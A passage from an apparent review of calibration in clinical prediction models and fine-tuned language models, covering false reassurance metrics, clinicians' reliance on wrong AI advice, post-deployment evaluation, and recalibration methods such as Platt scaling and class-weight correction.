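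The gaps are equally large in real data. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, the 223 patients with cancer accounted for 0.26% of the skipped mammograms but 25.8% of all 864 cancers. Trauma hospitals face the same choice of denominator when they count severely injured patients who did not get a full trauma team. In a Swedish study, *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team*, 50 such patients made up 4.8% of everyone treated without a full team and 53.8% of the severely injured. In another, *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, 47 such patients made up 11.2% of those treated without a full team and 28.8% of the severely injured.

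The choice of denominator can decide whether a hospital meets a safety target. *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index*, a study of injured children, cites the American College of Surgeons' limit of 5% for such misses. The 50 Swedish patients give a rate just within this limit with one denominator and more than ten times the limit with the other. The study of children also notes criticism that the conventional method, which divides by all patients without a full team, understates misses when most injuries are minor. Because only 0.07% of the children died, the study divided by the number of deaths instead.

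### *CURA*'s results

Wang and colleagues calculated their false reassurance rate for BioGPT on all five outcomes. *CURA* had the lowest rate on four of them, with substantial reductions for death within 7 and 30 days of discharge. Monte Carlo dropout did slightly better on the fifth, death in hospital. One of the four, discharge within 12 hours, has little to do with safety, because a "false reassurance" there is a confident prediction of a longer stay for someone who went home early.

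They repeated the calculation with both limits set to 0.05 and then to 0.15. Lowering the limits shrinks the safe region and reduces the rate for every method, while raising them increases the rate. At 0.05, *CURA* generally had the lowest rate or close to it for early discharge and death after discharge, but was only competitive for death in hospital and long intensive-care stays. At 0.15, it had clear advantages for early discharge and death after discharge.

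Wang and colleagues also plotted missed deaths against workload reduction for the seven-day outcome. As with the risk–coverage curve, they let the model handle a growing share of patients, starting with the most certain predictions, but they counted only missed deaths per 1,000 patients handled. If the 90,000 patients in the example above had the lowest uncertainty, there would be 2.2 missed deaths per 1,000 at a 90% workload reduction, compared with about 8.8 for 90,000 patients picked at random.

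Over most of the range, *CURA* missed fewer deaths than the other methods at the same workload. This is better evidence than the false reassurance rate because the number of patients is the same for every method. However, the curve cannot reveal overgrown logits. Doubling every logit lowers the model's uncertainty about every patient but keeps the patients in the same order and on the same side of 50%, so the curve stays the same. The curve mainly reflects ranking, which *CURA* improved on this task.

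The curve also leaves out false alarms. The model would automatically handle a patient with a predicted risk of 99% too, but the curve would record no error if that patient survived.

Two further comparisons favored *CURA* but also mostly measure ranking. With all the methods, patients with low uncertainty rarely died and those with high uncertainty died more often, and this pattern was strongest with *CURA*. Uncertainty rises with predicted risk up to 50%, so for a rare outcome this largely means that patients with higher predicted risks died more often. *CURA* also had a larger area under the precision–recall curve among the most certain patients at most workloads, but that area depends on how many deaths remain in the group, which can differ between methods.

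### What moves the rate

Wang and colleagues did not test their rate on models of known quality. The analysis below follows from their definition and event rates, but it is not their own.

*CURA*'s rate is one minus the sensitivity at a risk threshold of about 1.3%, even though its limit on predicted risk is 10%. This is because the rate also requires an uncertainty below 0.1, which restricts it to patients with a predicted risk below about 1.3% or above about 98.7%. The limit on predicted risk only excludes the patients near 100%, so a limit of 5% or 50% would give the same result. If a patient with a predicted risk of 5% dies, the death is not counted as false reassurance, even though a hospital that flags patients at NYUTron's threshold of 7% would have treated the patient as low-risk.

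Constant forecasts show how sensitive the rate is to this threshold. A forecast of 0.88% for every patient is calibrated on average for death within seven days, and its false reassurance rate is 100%. A forecast of 50% for everyone is useless and far too high, and its rate is zero. The table gives the rate for a forecast that always equals the event rate, at the three limits that Wang and colleagues used:

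| Outcome | Event rate | Limit 0.05 (risk below 0.56%) | Limit 0.10 (risk below 1.30%) | Limit 0.15 (risk below 2.15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Death within 7 days | 0.88% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Over 24 hours in intensive care | 2.50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Death within 30 days | 2.87% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

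Whether these equally uninformative forecasts score perfectly or as badly as possible depends only on which side of the threshold the event rate falls.

Models with varied predictions are less extreme, but the same influences are at work. Let s be the share of patients in the safe region, m their average predicted risk, k the number of deaths among them divided by the number the model predicted, and r the event rate for all patients. Then

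false reassurance rate = s × m × k / r

Of these four numbers, only k measures calibration within the safe region. A model can have a low rate because k is low, but also because it puts very few patients in the region. Compare two invented models for the same 100,000 patients:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the safe region | 90,000 | 20,000 |
| Their average predicted risk | 0.22% | 0.05% |
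| Deaths predicted among them | 200 | 10 |
| Deaths observed among them | 200 | 50 |
| False omission rate | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| *CURA*'s false reassurance rate | 22.7% | 5.7% |
| Survivors outside the safe region | 9,320 | 79,170 |

Model B understates risk by a factor of five for the patients it rates as safest, and these patients die slightly more often than those Model A rates as safest. However, Model B's false reassurance rate is a quarter of Model A's.

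The false reassurance rate rises when a model's logits are too extreme, which is the distortion that matters most. If they are twice as large as they should be, patients with true risks of up to 10% fall below the 1.3% threshold, and more deaths count as false reassurance. But a developer can lower the rate by raising every predicted risk. With a class weight of 10, a prediction of 1.3% corresponds to a true risk of 0.13%, so only patients below that level are still classified as safe. Van Calster and colleagues describe this as a general flaw of measures based on yes-or-no classification. At most thresholds that matter in practice, a model with the wrong probabilities can have a better expected score than one with the right ones.

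It is therefore unclear why *CURA*'s rate was lower. For death within seven days, better ranking is probably part of the reason. But *CURA* also moved many predictions away from near-zero uncertainty, which probably left fewer patients in the safe region. Wang and colleagues do not report how many patients each method placed in that region or how many deaths it predicted among them. Those two figures would show how much of the improvement came from calibration.

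### What to report with it

The most useful addition is the ratio of observed to predicted deaths in the safe region, which is k in the formula. Medical statisticians call this the observed-to-expected ratio and usually calculate it for all patients, but it works equally well for a group chosen by predicted risk. Suppose 200 of the 90,000 patients in the region die. If the average predicted risk in the region was 0.22%, the ratio is about 1 and the model's average prediction was accurate. If the average was 0.05%, the model predicted only 45 deaths, so the ratio is 4.4 and the model was badly overconfident that these patients were safe.

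Small hospitals will need confidence intervals, which Habibzadeh also recommends for measures of diagnostic error. At the same rates, a hospital with 5,000 discharges would have 44 deaths, ten of them in the safe region. The false reassurance rate would again be about 23%, but its 95% interval would run from roughly 13% to 37%, too wide to distinguish a modest improvement from chance.

Reducing the share of cancers missed can increase the number of false alarms. Bernstein and colleagues also tested a lower cutoff of 0.05, which reduced the number of cancers among the skipped mammograms from 223 to 49, and the share of all cancers that went unread from 25.8% to 5.7%, without any change to the model. But radiologists would have had to read 72,287 mammograms from patients without cancer, up from 28,368.

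Van Calster and colleagues recommend weighing misses against false alarms using net benefit, which is the number of events caught minus a penalty for each false alarm. The penalty is t/(1 − t), where t is the risk threshold. At a threshold of 10%, catching one event counts as much as avoiding nine false alarms. At 1.3%, it counts as much as avoiding about 76. At the 1.3% threshold, Model A has a net benefit of 680 − 9,320/76, or about 557 deaths caught per 100,000 patients. Model B's is 830 − 79,170/76, or about −212. Although Model B has a much lower false reassurance rate, a hospital with these priorities would do better to flag nobody than to use it.

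This calculation also shows why the threshold should be based on the clinical decision. A threshold of 1.3% makes sense if staff would accept 76 unnecessary reviews to find one patient who would otherwise die, but Wang and colleagues derived it from a round number for uncertainty.

Results by patient group matter because misses are rarely spread evenly. In *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, children made up 12.8% of the severely injured patients who did not get a full team and 2.6% of those who did. By these percentages, triage missed about six of nine severely injured children, compared with 41 of 154 older patients. Nine children are too few for a precise estimate, but an overall rate would not have shown this difference. The other Swedish study found that patients aged 60 and over were more likely to be missed. Van Calster and colleagues suggest separate calibration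 plots for groups that researchers specify in advance.

For deaths after discharge, one of these groups should be patients who leave for hospice care. Their deaths are expected, and a model can easily predict them if the discharge summary mentions the hospice. Suppose half of the 880 deaths in the example were hospice patients and the model flagged all of them. The 200 misses would then come from the other 440 deaths, and the false reassurance rate among patients whom staff expected to survive would be 45%, compared with 23% overall. Wang and colleagues do not report results separately for hospice patients.

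## How clinicians respond to wrong predictions, and models in hospital use

A false reassurance harms a patient only if it changes what staff do, for example if they send home someone they would otherwise have kept in hospital. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which clinicians judged test cases with AI advice that the researchers knew to be wrong. Most of these experiments varied only whether the advice was correct, so they can show how readily clinicians follow bad advice, but not whether the confidence attached to it affects them, which is the question relevant to calibration.

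### Wrong advice and clinical decisions

In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested 259 clinicians from nine US states on real cases of acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, then chose treatments. They judged three cases alone and six with help from a model that scored each condition from 0 to 100. About half the clinicians saw every score. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of most of the scores that the researchers had identified as misleading.

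The results below concern 28 predictions that were right only 10% of the time on average:

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Present conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Wrong scores lowered the clinicians' accuracy by ten percentage points, mostly through overdiagnosis. The last row is closer to a case of false reassurance, because the model usually gave these conditions a low score. The increase there was only five points and was not statistically significant. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that wrong high scores mislead clinicians than that wrong low scores do, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect of low scores.

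Hiding the wrong scores restored overall accuracy, but clinicians still missed more conditions than they had without AI, and they left 35% more untreated. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though all had passed a check that they understood the message. This is a problem for the kind of triage Miller describes for *CURA*, in which the model handles confident cases and clinicians review the rest. Simulations of such systems usually assume that clinicians will decide as they would without the model.

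The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected comparisons with them, but not the comparison between the two randomized groups. A 2023 trial with 457 clinicians and the same kind of patients had found a similar loss. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. The loss was 9 points when the model also gave image-based explanations, but that difference could be due to chance.

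Language models can mislead physicians trained to use them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

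Physicians who received the planted errors scored an average of 73% on reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Only half of their cases contained errors, so the errors probably lowered scores on those cases by closer to 28 points. Every participant had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed suggestions are worse than no suggestions.

The largest effects come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The radiologists first read ten mammograms with correct suggestions, to build trust in the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly.

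Advice can also change a patient's treatment without changing the clinician's reading of the case. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents with wrong risk estimates for breast images. In 19.4% of the cases that residents had put in the correct diagnostic category, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. The opposite pattern, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. Similarly, a doctor might read a discharged patient's note correctly but decide against a follow-up visit because of a low risk score.

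### Clinicians who resisted wrong advice

Some clinicians mostly ignore AI advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* recorded dermatologists' decisions before and after they saw a system's advice. They kept their answer 86% of the time when they had been right and the advice was wrong, but adopted the advice only 10% of the time when they had been wrong and it was right. Wrong advice therefore overturned correct decisions at a slightly higher rate (about 14%) than correct advice fixed wrong ones.

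*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) compared 153 primary care physicians with 623 lay people on skin diseases. Lay people deferred to a language model's explanations, both right and wrong. Incorrect assistance did not mislead the physicians, according to MIT IMES's summary, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Novices seem more vulnerable. In a trial with 111 medical students, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

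Expertise explains part of the disagreement between these experiments. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect advice, and experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. In the respiratory failure experiment, wrong scores lowered accuracy by 21 points among physician assistants and nurse practitioners and by 6 points among physicians, although these groups were too small for a reliable comparison.

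When clinicians see the advice probably matters too. The dermatologists committed to an answer before they saw it, whereas the clinicians in the respiratory failure study saw the scores first. Xu and colleagues found that showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse results when the suggestion was wrong. If a risk score appears automatically in a patient's record, the doctor will often see it before making a judgment.

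### Experiments that varied displayed confidence

To test whether miscalibration itself does harm, researchers need to vary the confidence people see while keeping the advice equally accurate. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared groups that saw well-calibrated, overconfident or underconfident AI. The participants were not described as clinicians. The misuse rate, which measures reliance on wrong advice, was 41% in the overconfident group and 28% in the well-calibrated group. Only 26% of the overconfident group recognized that the AI was overconfident.

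In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence matched the correctness of its answer and by 2 points when it did not. People accepted wrong answers that came with high confidence and rejected right answers that came with low confidence.

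Fregosi and colleagues counted an individual answer as calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. The experiment therefore shows the value of confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration. The two conditions also used different puzzles, so differences in difficulty may have contributed to the result.

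Evidence from clinicians is much weaker. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 US radiologists, oncologists and other professionals to classify breast ultrasound images. The participants worked through five stages in a fixed order and saw the model's probabilities from the third stage on. When the model's highest probability was below 90%, they trusted the model less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide than when they saw no probability.

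Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high confidence led to overreliance and reduced diagnostic accuracy. Their figures do not support this well:

| Displayed confidence | Change in accuracy | Published p-value | Implied standard error | Implied standard error if p-values are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −8.7 points | 0.675 | 20.8 points | 3.7 points |
| High | −1.5 points | 0.020 | 0.6 points | 3.6 points |

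The large difference in precision between two estimates from the same model and participants is hard to explain. Swapping the two p-values would make the standard errors almost equal, so a transcription error is likely. If so, accuracy was lower on the images with low confidence, probably because they were harder, and was not significantly lower on those with high confidence.

Two other results suggest that a displayed percentage may have little effect on doctors. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that clinicians' average confidence in their own diagnoses was 7.82 when the system displayed high confidence and 7.69 when it displayed uncertainty. About half of that small gap was present even when the display left out the system's certainty. In a randomized experiment, 220 physicians read chest X-rays with simulated advice that came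 with a randomly chosen confidence between 65% and 94%. The number had no clear effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses.

Displaying a model's uncertainty also helps least when the model is confidently wrong. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts viewed images of blood cells with a model's predictions and uncertainty scores. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Explanations of the uncertainty improved their judgment of correct predictions with low uncertainty and of wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The study reports no such improvement for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, where the display gave no sign of a problem. Five experts are too few for firm conclusions, but the result is to be expected, because an uncertainty score computed from an overconfident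 probability will be too low.

All of these experiments displayed confidence in a diagnosis or an answer. None showed clinicians the same patient with a predicted risk of death of either 0.5% or 3% and recorded whether they sent the patient home. They also do not establish how much a language model's wording matters. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured text conveys more confidence than is justified, but found no study that had tested this directly.

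### Language models and risk scores in hospitals

Few studies have examined language models in routine care. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviews 78 studies published up to April 2026. Only nine involved real clinical use, while 52 relied on benchmarks or past records and 17 simulated a clinical workflow. Nine studies described monitoring after deployment. Fourteen evaluated models fine-tuned for a medical domain, but the review does not report how many of those 14 studies involved clinical use.

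NYUTron is one of the few fine-tuned models for clinical notes that have been tested prospectively. From January to April 2022, its developers ran it on discharge notes at NYU Langone as doctors signed them, without using its predictions to change care. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 led to a readmission within 30 days. The model flagged 2,692 of these (82%), and 21% of all the patients it flagged were readmitted.

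By these figures, the model flagged about 13,100 discharges (45%) and missed 579 readmissions among the remaining 16,200. The readmission rate among unflagged patients was therefore about 3.6%, roughly a third of the overall rate of 11.2%. The flags were informative, but counting them cannot show whether 2% of patients with a predicted risk of 2% were readmitted. Six physicians later reviewed 100 of the flagged readmissions to judge whether they were preventable. They did not review the 579 missed readmissions, where the model could have falsely reassured clinicians.

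The Epic Sepsis Model, an older risk score, predicts sepsis from data such as vital signs and laboratory results and does not use a language model. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) independently evaluated it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. At the University of Michigan's hospital, its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 its developer had reported, and its calibration was poor.

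At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of 38,455 hospital stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). Sepsis occurred in 5.4% of the stays without an alert, compared with 6.6% of all stays, so the absence of an alert meant only a slightly lower risk of sepsis. A hospital could have missed this if it looked only at the share of unflagged stays without sepsis, which was almost 95%.

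### Why outcomes after deployment are hard to interpret

Once staff act on predictions, a hospital can no longer test calibration simply by comparing predicted risks with outcomes. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of readmission and 9,000 patients a 2% risk. Nurses telephone everyone in the first group and prevent a quarter of the readmissions:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Readmissions without calls | Readmissions with calls |
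|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 150 |
| 2% | 9,000 | 180 | 180 |

The first group's observed rate drops to 15%, so the model appears to overestimate high risks. Its calibration slope falls from 1 to 0.86, which looks like overconfidence, although the predictions were correct and the calls worked.

If the developers then retrain the model on these records, it will learn that such patients have a 15% risk, which is their risk with a telephone call prompted by the old model. The new model will therefore understate their risk without a call. If the hospital's threshold for a call is between 15% and 20%, these patients will no longer receive one, and 20% of them will again be readmitted.

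Low predictions can distort outcomes in the other direction if they lead staff to monitor patients less closely, because a treatable complication may then become fatal. The death counts against the model's calibration, even though reduced care was part of the cause. For outcomes that depend on a diagnosis, less monitoring can also hide the model's errors, because nobody finds the disease it missed. Deaths are harder to overlook, though a hospital may not hear about those that happen at home or in another hospital.

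A silent trial like NYUTron's avoids these problems because nobody acts on the predictions, but it cannot show how staff would respond to them. A hospital could measure that by randomly choosing the patients or wards for which staff see the predictions, then comparing outcomes. It could also test calibration on the patients whose predictions stayed hidden, since nobody would have acted on those predictions.

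### Reporting standards and regulation

The main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), already covers calibration. It is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test such models by any method. Under the guideline, researchers should specify how they measured performance, including calibration, discrimination and clinical utility. Those who corrected for class imbalance should also explain why and how they did so, and state whether they recalibrated the model afterward. By that standard, Wang and colleagues left out important details about their class weighting.

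A companion document, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025), adapts the checklist to language models and emphasizes transparency, human oversight and performance on the specific task. Both documents cover what researchers should report, without setting a level of calibration that a model must reach before a hospital uses it.

US law relies heavily on the clinician's judgment. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software lets health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on them. The statute does not mention calibration. The experiments on wrong advice suggest that being able to review a recommendation may not be enough protection, since the physicians in Pakistan could ignore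 ChatGPT and had other diagnostic resources.

None of the experiments or hospital evaluations described here connects fine-tuning to miscalibration and then to patient harm. To do so, a study would have to compare a clinical notes model's calibration at different stages of fine-tuning, show its predictions to clinicians, and record what happened to the patients it rated as low-risk.

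## Which corrections work, and what they cannot fix

The right correction depends on what is wrong with the predicted risks. A developer can find out by measuring the calibration slope and intercept on patients the model has not seen:

| Result on held-out patients | Likely fault | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Slope below 1, intercept near 0 | Overgrown logits | Platt scaling, or a temperature if the outcomes are about equally common |
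| Slope near 1, intercept far below 0 | Class weighting or resampling | Class-weight inverse or a new intercept |
| Slope below 1, intercept far below 0 | Both | Platt scaling |
| Slope near 1, intercept near 0, low AUROC | Poor ranking | A better model or more information |

Some models need no correction. In *Label leakage unmasked* (2026), an autism-screening model's predicted probabilities were already close to the observed rates, and Platt scaling raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 2.1% to 3.3%.

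### Risks that are too extreme

Scaling the logits by a single temperature can be enough if their excessive size is the only fault and no outcome is rare. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared corrections for Llama-2-7B, a general language model, after fine-tuning on several question sets. On difficult school science questions, temperature scaling cut ECE from 26.1% to 4.6%.

Platt scaling is usually the right correction for a rare outcome. It replaces the logit z with a × z + b, where a and b come from a logistic regression of the outcome on z in held-out patients. The same regression gives the calibration slope, but here its predicted probability replaces the original prediction.

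### Risks shifted by class weighting

Temperature scaling cannot undo class weighting. Balanced weights give a patient with the average risk of 0.88% a predicted risk of 50%. This corresponds to a logit of 0, which stays 0 when divided by any temperature.

The exact correction divides the predicted odds by the class weight w. If p′ is the weighted model's prediction, the corrected risk is

p = p′ / (p′ + w(1 − p′))

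For this patient, w is 113, so the prediction of 50% becomes p = 0.5 / (0.5 + 113 × 0.5), or 0.88%. A prediction of 20% would become 0.22%.

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) derived this inverse in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* and tested it on 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which showed pneumonia. They trained image networks with class weights equivalent to 1, 9 and 99. Higher weights pushed the predictions further above the observed pneumonia rates, and the size of the error closely followed the formula. In their calibration plots, the inverse brought the predictions back to the observed rates.

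The inverse needs no held-out outcomes, which is an advantage when deaths are rare, but it assumes that training produced the full shift of ln(w). Caplin and colleagues averaged the predictions of several networks, which removes some of the noise. In Goto's product recommendation models, the inverse helped only in the two where training had produced most of the shift and no outputs were rounded to exactly 1. A correction fitted to outcomes was more robust. It raised the ranking score of the worst-affected model from 0.117 to 0.784, close to the 0.808 of the same model without weights.

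Another option is to refit only the intercept. After resampling, Van den Goorbergh and colleagues did this with the original training data, and the median calibration intercepts returned to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in the scenario where logistic regression had failed to converge. Reusing the training data worked for these small models, but a language model that has memorized its training notes would need data from held-out patients. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* reports a similar recovery in tree-based models after one round of Platt scaling or isotonic regression.

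If a model has both faults, the inverse alone can create false reassurance, as in the earlier example, where a true risk of 0.1% became 0.01%. Platt scaling with a = 0.5 and b = −4.7 avoids this by turning that patient's original logit of −4.4 into −6.9, which is a risk of 0.1%.

It is simpler to leave out the weights and lower the threshold for flagging patients. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that correcting for imbalance and then recalibrating is worth the effort only if it improves discrimination, which it did not do in their study.

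### Patients in the wrong order

Temperature scaling, the class-weight inverse and Platt scaling with a positive slope are strictly increasing functions of the original prediction, so they never change how patients rank by predicted risk. Suppose a model predicts a 0.2% risk for a patient with early sepsis whose true risk is 10%, and a 0.3% risk for a patient whose true risk is 0.3%. Any strictly increasing correction that raises the first prediction to 10% must raise the second above 10%, along with every other prediction that was higher than 0.2%. In practice, a correction fits the average outcome of patients with similar predictions, so the predicted risk for the patient with sepsis remains among the lowest.

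*Justifying model complexity* (2026) shows this limit in a model that detects responses to pain under anesthesia. Platt scaling reduced ECE from 15.1% to 5.1% but left the AUROC at 0.649. With isotonic regression, the study reports an ECE of less than a millionth of a percentage point and an AUROC of 0.663. On the data used to fit it, isotonic regression matches the observed rates exactly and can raise the AUROC by turning wrongly ordered pairs into ties, so the isotonic figures probably do not reflect performance on new patients.

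Better ranking reduces missed deaths. Suppose 880 of 100,000 discharged patients die within a week, and the logits of those who die and those who survive follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.85, about 375 of the deaths occur among the 90% of patients with the lowest predicted risks. Raising the AUROC to 0.90 cuts this to about 260, whereas recalibration leaves it at 375. *CURA* improved BioGPT's AUROC by almost 0.05. In the study by Bakumenko and colleagues, adding vital signs to notes improved AUROC by somewhat less.

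A hospital can also correct predictions separately for different groups of patients. For example, a higher intercept for patients with metastatic cancer would rank them above other patients with the same score. The ranking changes because the correction uses the diagnosis a second time. Estimating the difference between groups requires enough deaths in each one.

### Corrections tested on medical tasks

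*A Study of Calibration as a Measurement of Trustworthiness* (2025) tested nine language models on 13 biomedical datasets, for tasks such as finding relations between entities in a text. It measured confidence from the models' written statements of confidence, from agreement among repeated answers, or from a mixture of the two. Before correction, the average calibration error ranged from 23.9% to 46.6% depending on the task. Medicine-Llama3-8B had the lowest average error of the nine models, at 29.8%.

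Isotonic regression and histogram binning, both fitted after training, reduced the best average calibration errors to between 0.1% and 4.1%. Even severely miscalibrated confidence can therefore be corrected on average. But a low calibration error does not show that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and the study measured confidence in answers, not predicted risk.

Ensembles instead address random variation between training runs. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Clinical Outcome Predictions with (Large) Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ensembles on the records of 6,739 Stanford patients, which consisted of medical codes rather than notes. A frozen pre-trained network summarized each record, and small networks trained on top of it predicted ten outcomes, including long hospital stays and abnormal laboratory results.

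Averaging five of these small networks lowered ECE for all ten outcomes. For anemia, ECE fell from 32.1% to 19.9%, and to 15.9% when each network learned to predict several related outcomes at once. This multi-task training lowered the ensemble's ECE for eight outcomes and raised it for the other two.

The largest improvements are misleading because the single networks used for comparison had apparently learned nothing. For low platelet counts, the ensemble reduced ECE from 48.6% to 1.8%, and the result for high potassium was similar, but the single networks for both outcomes had an NLL of 0.69, the same as predicting 50% for everyone. The anemia networks had an NLL of 1.79, which suggests many confident errors. Even the multi-task ensemble had an NLL of 0.81 for anemia, worse than predicting 50% for everyone.

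Averaging helped much more here than it did for Wang and colleagues, whose networks all shared the upward shift from class weighting.

### Fine-tuning that limits confidence

Developers can also try to prevent overconfidence during fine-tuning. In smaller classifiers, they can use label smoothing or preserve pre-trained features. For generative models, Somers and Kim (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models for Uncertainty Quantification*, tried updating the weights only when the model had not yet learned an answer well enough. They fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 on MMLU questions. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more overconfident, while conditional updates made it more underconfident.

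This is direct evidence that fine-tuning can worsen overconfidence, though only for one small model on examination questions. The remedy could also work poorly for rare outcomes. If training skipped every patient whose actual outcome the model already gave a probability of at least 90%, it would stop lowering survivors' predicted risk of death at about 10%. Like label smoothing, the method would then leave few patients with a low predicted risk.

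Abumelha, AL-Ghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, fine-tuned Mistral Nemo to find specific symptoms and history in notes that medical students had written for a licensing examination. In a second round of training, they added a penalty when the model was confident about a wrong finding or missed one that was in the note.

In the version trained on 100 notes, ECE rose from 6.0% to 14.7% over five training passes, while the Brier score improved from 0.087 to 0.036. The F1 score, which combines the share of extracted findings that are correct with the share of true findings extracted, rose from 0.82 to 0.99, but average confidence stayed at 84%. The model became underconfident by about 15 percentage points, which accounts for the whole ECE. A simple upward correction to its confidence scores could remove most of that gap.

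Abumelha and colleagues consider underconfidence preferable to overconfidence in medicine. That is reasonable for a model that extracts findings, because low confidence prompts someone to check them. But when a model that predicts death is underconfident about survival, it overestimates the risk of death, which reduces false reassurances but increases false alarms.

Bayesian LoRA methods account for the many different weights that are compatible with a small training set. Lin and colleagues learn a probability distribution over LoRA's thin matrices rather than a single version of them. For each prediction, they draw several versions from this distribution and average the resulting probabilities. When the versions disagree, averaging makes a low prediction less extreme. For example, if two versions give a patient logits of −6 and −2, the average risk is 6.1%, whereas the average logit of −4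 would give 1.8%.

The table gives their ECE results in percent for Llama-2-7B. The Laplace method estimates a distribution around the weights after ordinary training, and BLoB learns one during training. For the last three rows, the model was trained on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested on questions from unfamiliar subjects.

| Test questions | Plain LoRA | Temperature | Laplace | BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA |
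|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small training set | 30.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 4.9 |
| Difficult school science | 26.1 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| Health (unfamiliar) | 34.2 | 17.4 | 17.6 | 16.4 | 12.9 |
| Law (unfamiliar) | 35.2 | 22.7 | 23.9 | 25.3 | 16.5 |
| Engineering (unfamiliar) | 38.4 | 16.1 | 12.8 | 22.3 | 20.4 |

Every correction improved on plain LoRA, but none was best in every case. Bayesian-LoRA did best on the health questions, but its ECE of 12.9% is still high for a model that answered only about half of them correctly. Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which may account for part of the improvement. On mathematics problems, Bayesian-LoRA reduced the ECE of a 30-billion-parameter model from 9.0% to 6.3%, while temperature scaling made almost no difference.

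Bayesian-LoRA took 23% more training time than plain LoRA, and predicting with four sampled versions of the model took 2.8 times as long. Because Bayesian-LoRA changes the model itself, it can also improve or worsen the ranking of patients. These tests did not include rare outcomes or class weights.

### Sending uncertain cases to clinicians

A hospital can have clinicians review the patients whose predictions are least certain instead of correcting the model further. For a rare outcome such as death, these are mostly the patients with the highest predicted risks. The review workload rises steeply as the hospital tries to catch the remaining deaths.

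Take the earlier example of 100,000 discharges and 880 deaths, 200 of them among the 90,000 patients with the lowest predicted risks. If the logits again follow two bell curves of equal width, wider review would have these results:

| Patients reviewed | Deaths among patients not reviewed | Extra reviews per extra death reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 15 |
| 20,000 | 103 | 103 |
| 30,000 | 58 | 222 |
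| 50,000 | 19 | 506 |

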